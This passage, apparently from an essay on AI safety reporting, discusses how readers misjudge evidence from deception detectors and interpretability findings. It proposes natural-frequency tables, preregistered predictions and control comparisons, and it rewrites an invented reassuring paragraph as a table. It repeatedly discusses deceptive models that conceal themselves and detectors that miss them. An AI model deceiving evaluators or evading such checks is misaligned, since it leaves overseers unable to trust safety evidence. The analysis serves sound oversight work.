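A reader may understand every number in a table and still combine them badly. To interpret an alarm from a deception detector, for example, she needs to know how common deceptive models are and how often the detector flags deceptive and honest models. A table might state that 10 per cent of models are deceptive, and that the detector flags 60 per cent of deceptive models and 20 per cent of honest ones. Natural frequencies express the same facts as counts from one imagined group. Of 1,000 models, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 60 of these and 180 of the 900 honest ones. She can now see that 60 of the 240 flagged models, or a quarter, are deceptive.

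McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled 90 results from 30 papers on Bayesian reasoning problems. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that on average 4 per cent of people answered correctly with percentages and 24 per cent with counts. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports a larger gain among medical students, from 7 to 45 per cent.

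Layout also affected accuracy in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*. When people read percentages, 6 per cent of answers were correct with a paragraph and 22 per cent with a branching diagram. When they read counts, the figures were 42 and 60 per cent respectively. People were fastest with the diagram of counts, taking a median of about three minutes.

Most people in the pooled studies still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many turned the counts back into probabilities, the method they had learned at school, and then struggled with the harder calculation. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. A safety report should therefore also do the arithmetic and give the resulting estimate for several assumed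 rates of deception, since readers will disagree about how common it is.

Readers may not notice which format they understand better. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the test results correctly when they were given as percentages, compared with nearly 30 per cent when they were given as counts, yet people rated the two formats about equally useful.

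Schwartz and Woloshin, on the other hand, found that percentages alone worked as well in their boxes as percentages with counts, and sometimes better. The two findings are compatible because a patient comparing drugs only has to see which of two numbers is larger, and percentages are fine for that. Counts help when the reader has to combine numbers, as with a detector's error rates.

### Asking readers to explain the mechanism

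Another remedy is to let readers discover how little they understand. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account, rating their understanding again along the way. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overconfidence about mechanisms the illusion of explanatory depth.

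Executives may be about as prone to the illusion of explanatory depth as anyone else. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated it in three preregistered studies with 607 people, and giving people a sense of power changed it only slightly.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tried the exercise on explanations of a machine-learning model. Participants saw a spreadsheet of loan requests with the model's predicted default risk for each and coloured cells showing which facts had raised or lowered it. They explored the spreadsheet, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, predicted its output in eight new cases and then saw their scores. After each step they rated their understanding out of seven.

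Among 40 people supervised by a researcher, the average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they wrote the explanation. Among 107 people who worked alone online and spent less time on the explanation, it fell from 4.75 to 4.61, which could be chance. Seeing their scores lowered both groups' ratings, with the online group's falling from 4.63 to 3.64. The drop was justified, since they got fewer than three of the eight predictions right on average and would have got nearly two by guessing.

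A busy head of product is probably more like the people working alone, so a written summary might not make her more cautious. Her team could instead show her eight pairs of new tasks, ask her to use the diagram to predict which task in each pair the model fails more often, and then tell her how she did.

The exercise might also backfire. In the experiment with the invented files on firefighters, students who wrote an explanation held on to their belief more firmly after learning that the files were fake. Rozenblit and Keil measured how well people thought they understood, not what they believed, so the head of product could become less confident that she understands the diagram but more attached to its conclusion. Also asking her how a lying model could have produced the same diagram might help, though this is a guess.

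It is also unclear whether asking people to explain something makes them more modest only about that thing. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of explanatory depth. If the exercise makes people doubt themselves in general, it may lower their confidence in good diagrams as much as in bad ones.

### Remedies that may not work

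Teaching readers about interpretability may not stop them overweighting it, since a semester of neuroscience did not reduce students' preference for explanations containing irrelevant neuroscience. Printing internal and behavioural evidence side by side may not help either. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis found that the allure effect was larger when people saw explanations both with and without neuroscience, and a diagram next to a bare failure rate creates the same contrast. Presenting both kinds of evidence in one format, with the same entries for the cases examined, the error rates and the likelihood ratio, would weaken that contrast.

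More explanation is unlikely to be enough to stop people relying too much on an AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that explaining an AI's decisions does not prevent this by itself, and that confident wording makes people rely on the AI more.

Specific criticism has worked better. Mock jurors stopped giving extra weight to brain-scan lie detection after hearing the method challenged in cross-examination, and people pricing apartments made far fewer errors after reading a note that an apartment was unusual. Captioning a diagram with its most likely fault may therefore help more than a general statement that interpretability methods are imperfect.

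### Reporting rules that nobody has tested on safety readers

The weaknesses of internal evidence suggest several further rules for safety reports. Each rule addresses a known error, but nobody appears to have measured whether any of them changes a reader's estimate of a model's safety.

Researchers should state how many cases they examined and what they found in all of them. The caption on the diagram shown to the head of product could read: "We tried to diagram all 14 failures and got readable results for four, three of which had this box." She would then know that the team hadn't picked the only diagram that supported its explanation.

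They should also print the results for random or control features. Suppose weakening "list almost complete" cut the rate of false reports from 7 to 2 per cent on tasks where the payment came last. That drop would be good evidence that the feature matters if weakening each of 20 random directions by the same amount left the rate between 5 and 8 per cent, but it would mean little if several random directions also cut the rate to 2 per cent.

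Developers should list a detector's error rate next to each of its findings, whether reassuring or alarming, and note which cases researchers used to measure it. If nobody knows the rate, they should list it as "unknown", so that they can publish immature findings without making them look firmer than they are.

Predictions should come before the behavioural test. Before running the 200 tasks copied from customers' books, the head of product's team could write down that four or more false reports will count for the diagram and three or fewer against it. A result of three or fewer is about 12 times as likely if the old rate holds as if the diagram is right. Without a threshold set beforehand, a team that saw three false reports could decide that was close enough to support the diagram. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that preregistration (publishing predictions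 and methods before collecting data) helps scientists notice the limits of their own explanations, but the argument is philosophical and the paper does not test it.

Each diagram's caption should claim no more than the evidence supports. A box labelled "list almost complete" could mean that the information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, or that it causes false reports when the payment comes last. A reader who sees an arrow will probably assume the third meaning unless the caption limits the claim.

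The last proposal is for readers, such as the head of product, to write down how likely they think it is that the model is deceptive, both before and after reading the interpretability section. If a reader goes from 10 to 1 per cent, she has cut the odds to one eleventh of what they were, and a colleague can ask which finding was strong enough to justify that. Researchers have studied a related measure, in which people make their own decision before they see an AI's advice. Writing down a first estimate might make readers reluctant to move from it, so a company that adopted the practice could ask some readers for only the second estimate and compare the two groups.

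These rules would make reports longer, when few people finish them as it is, and a developer could follow every rule while choosing test cases that make its model look good. The rules would at least let an informed critic see what is missing.

### A persuasive paragraph rewritten as a table

Here is the kind of paragraph that might accompany the head of product's failure rate. It is invented.

> Our researchers looked inside the model for signs of deception. They found a feature that represents misleading the user, which becomes strongly active when the model reads about con artists and forged invoices. This feature stayed inactive throughout all 2,000 simulated tasks, including the 14 in which the model wrongly reported a payment. The model was not trying to deceive anyone.

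Everything before the paragraph's last sentence could be true, but the paragraph leaves out how often the feature fails to activate when a model is deceptive. Suppose the researchers had tested the feature on 50 models trained to deceive and 50 honest ones, and found the same rates as for the detector in the earlier worked example, which misses 40 per cent of deceptive models. The table presents the finding with those results.

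| Entry | Quiet deception feature |
|---|---|
| Question it bears on | Whether the model is deceptive; it gives no information on how often payments go wrong |
| Cases examined | 2,000 tasks; one feature, chosen before the tests |
| Result | No alarm |
| No alarm on deceptive test models | 20 of 50 |
| No alarm on honest test models | 40 of 50 |
| No alarm from a random feature | 41 of 50 deceptive, 40 of 50 honest |
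| Likelihood ratio | 0.5 (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.72) |
| If 100 of 1,000 such models are deceptive | 760 raise no alarm, and 40 of those are deceptive (5.3 per cent) |
| Main reason for doubt | The feature may respond to text about deception and not to the model's own lies |

A reader who accepted the paragraph's claim might lower her estimate of the chance of deception from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent and approve the release. If she used the table instead, she would estimate 5.3 per cent, just above the 5 per cent at which she would hold the model back. The interval for the likelihood ratio gives a range of 3.7 to 7.4 per cent, so the finding alone can't settle whether to release the model, and she has reason to ask for more evidence.

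A second column could show the behavioural evidence in the same form. If half of deceptive models conceal themselves, 300 clean scenarios have a likelihood ratio of 0.52, so she would see that the two findings are about equally strong. The table would need a warning against multiplying the two ratios unless researchers had checked the feature on deceptive models that passed the tests.

The rewriting omits the diagram's explanation that the model is completing a familiar pattern. That explanation may be right, and an engineer who wants to fix the false reports needs it. It could go in a separate part of the report as a hypothesis, with the test that would refute it.

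Readers could also trust the table too much. Irrelevant mathematics impresses people without mathematical training, and a column of figures may look more exact than it is. The interval accounts only for the small number of test models. A model that became deceptive by accident might differ from the 50 that researchers trained to deceive, and the error from that difference could be much larger.
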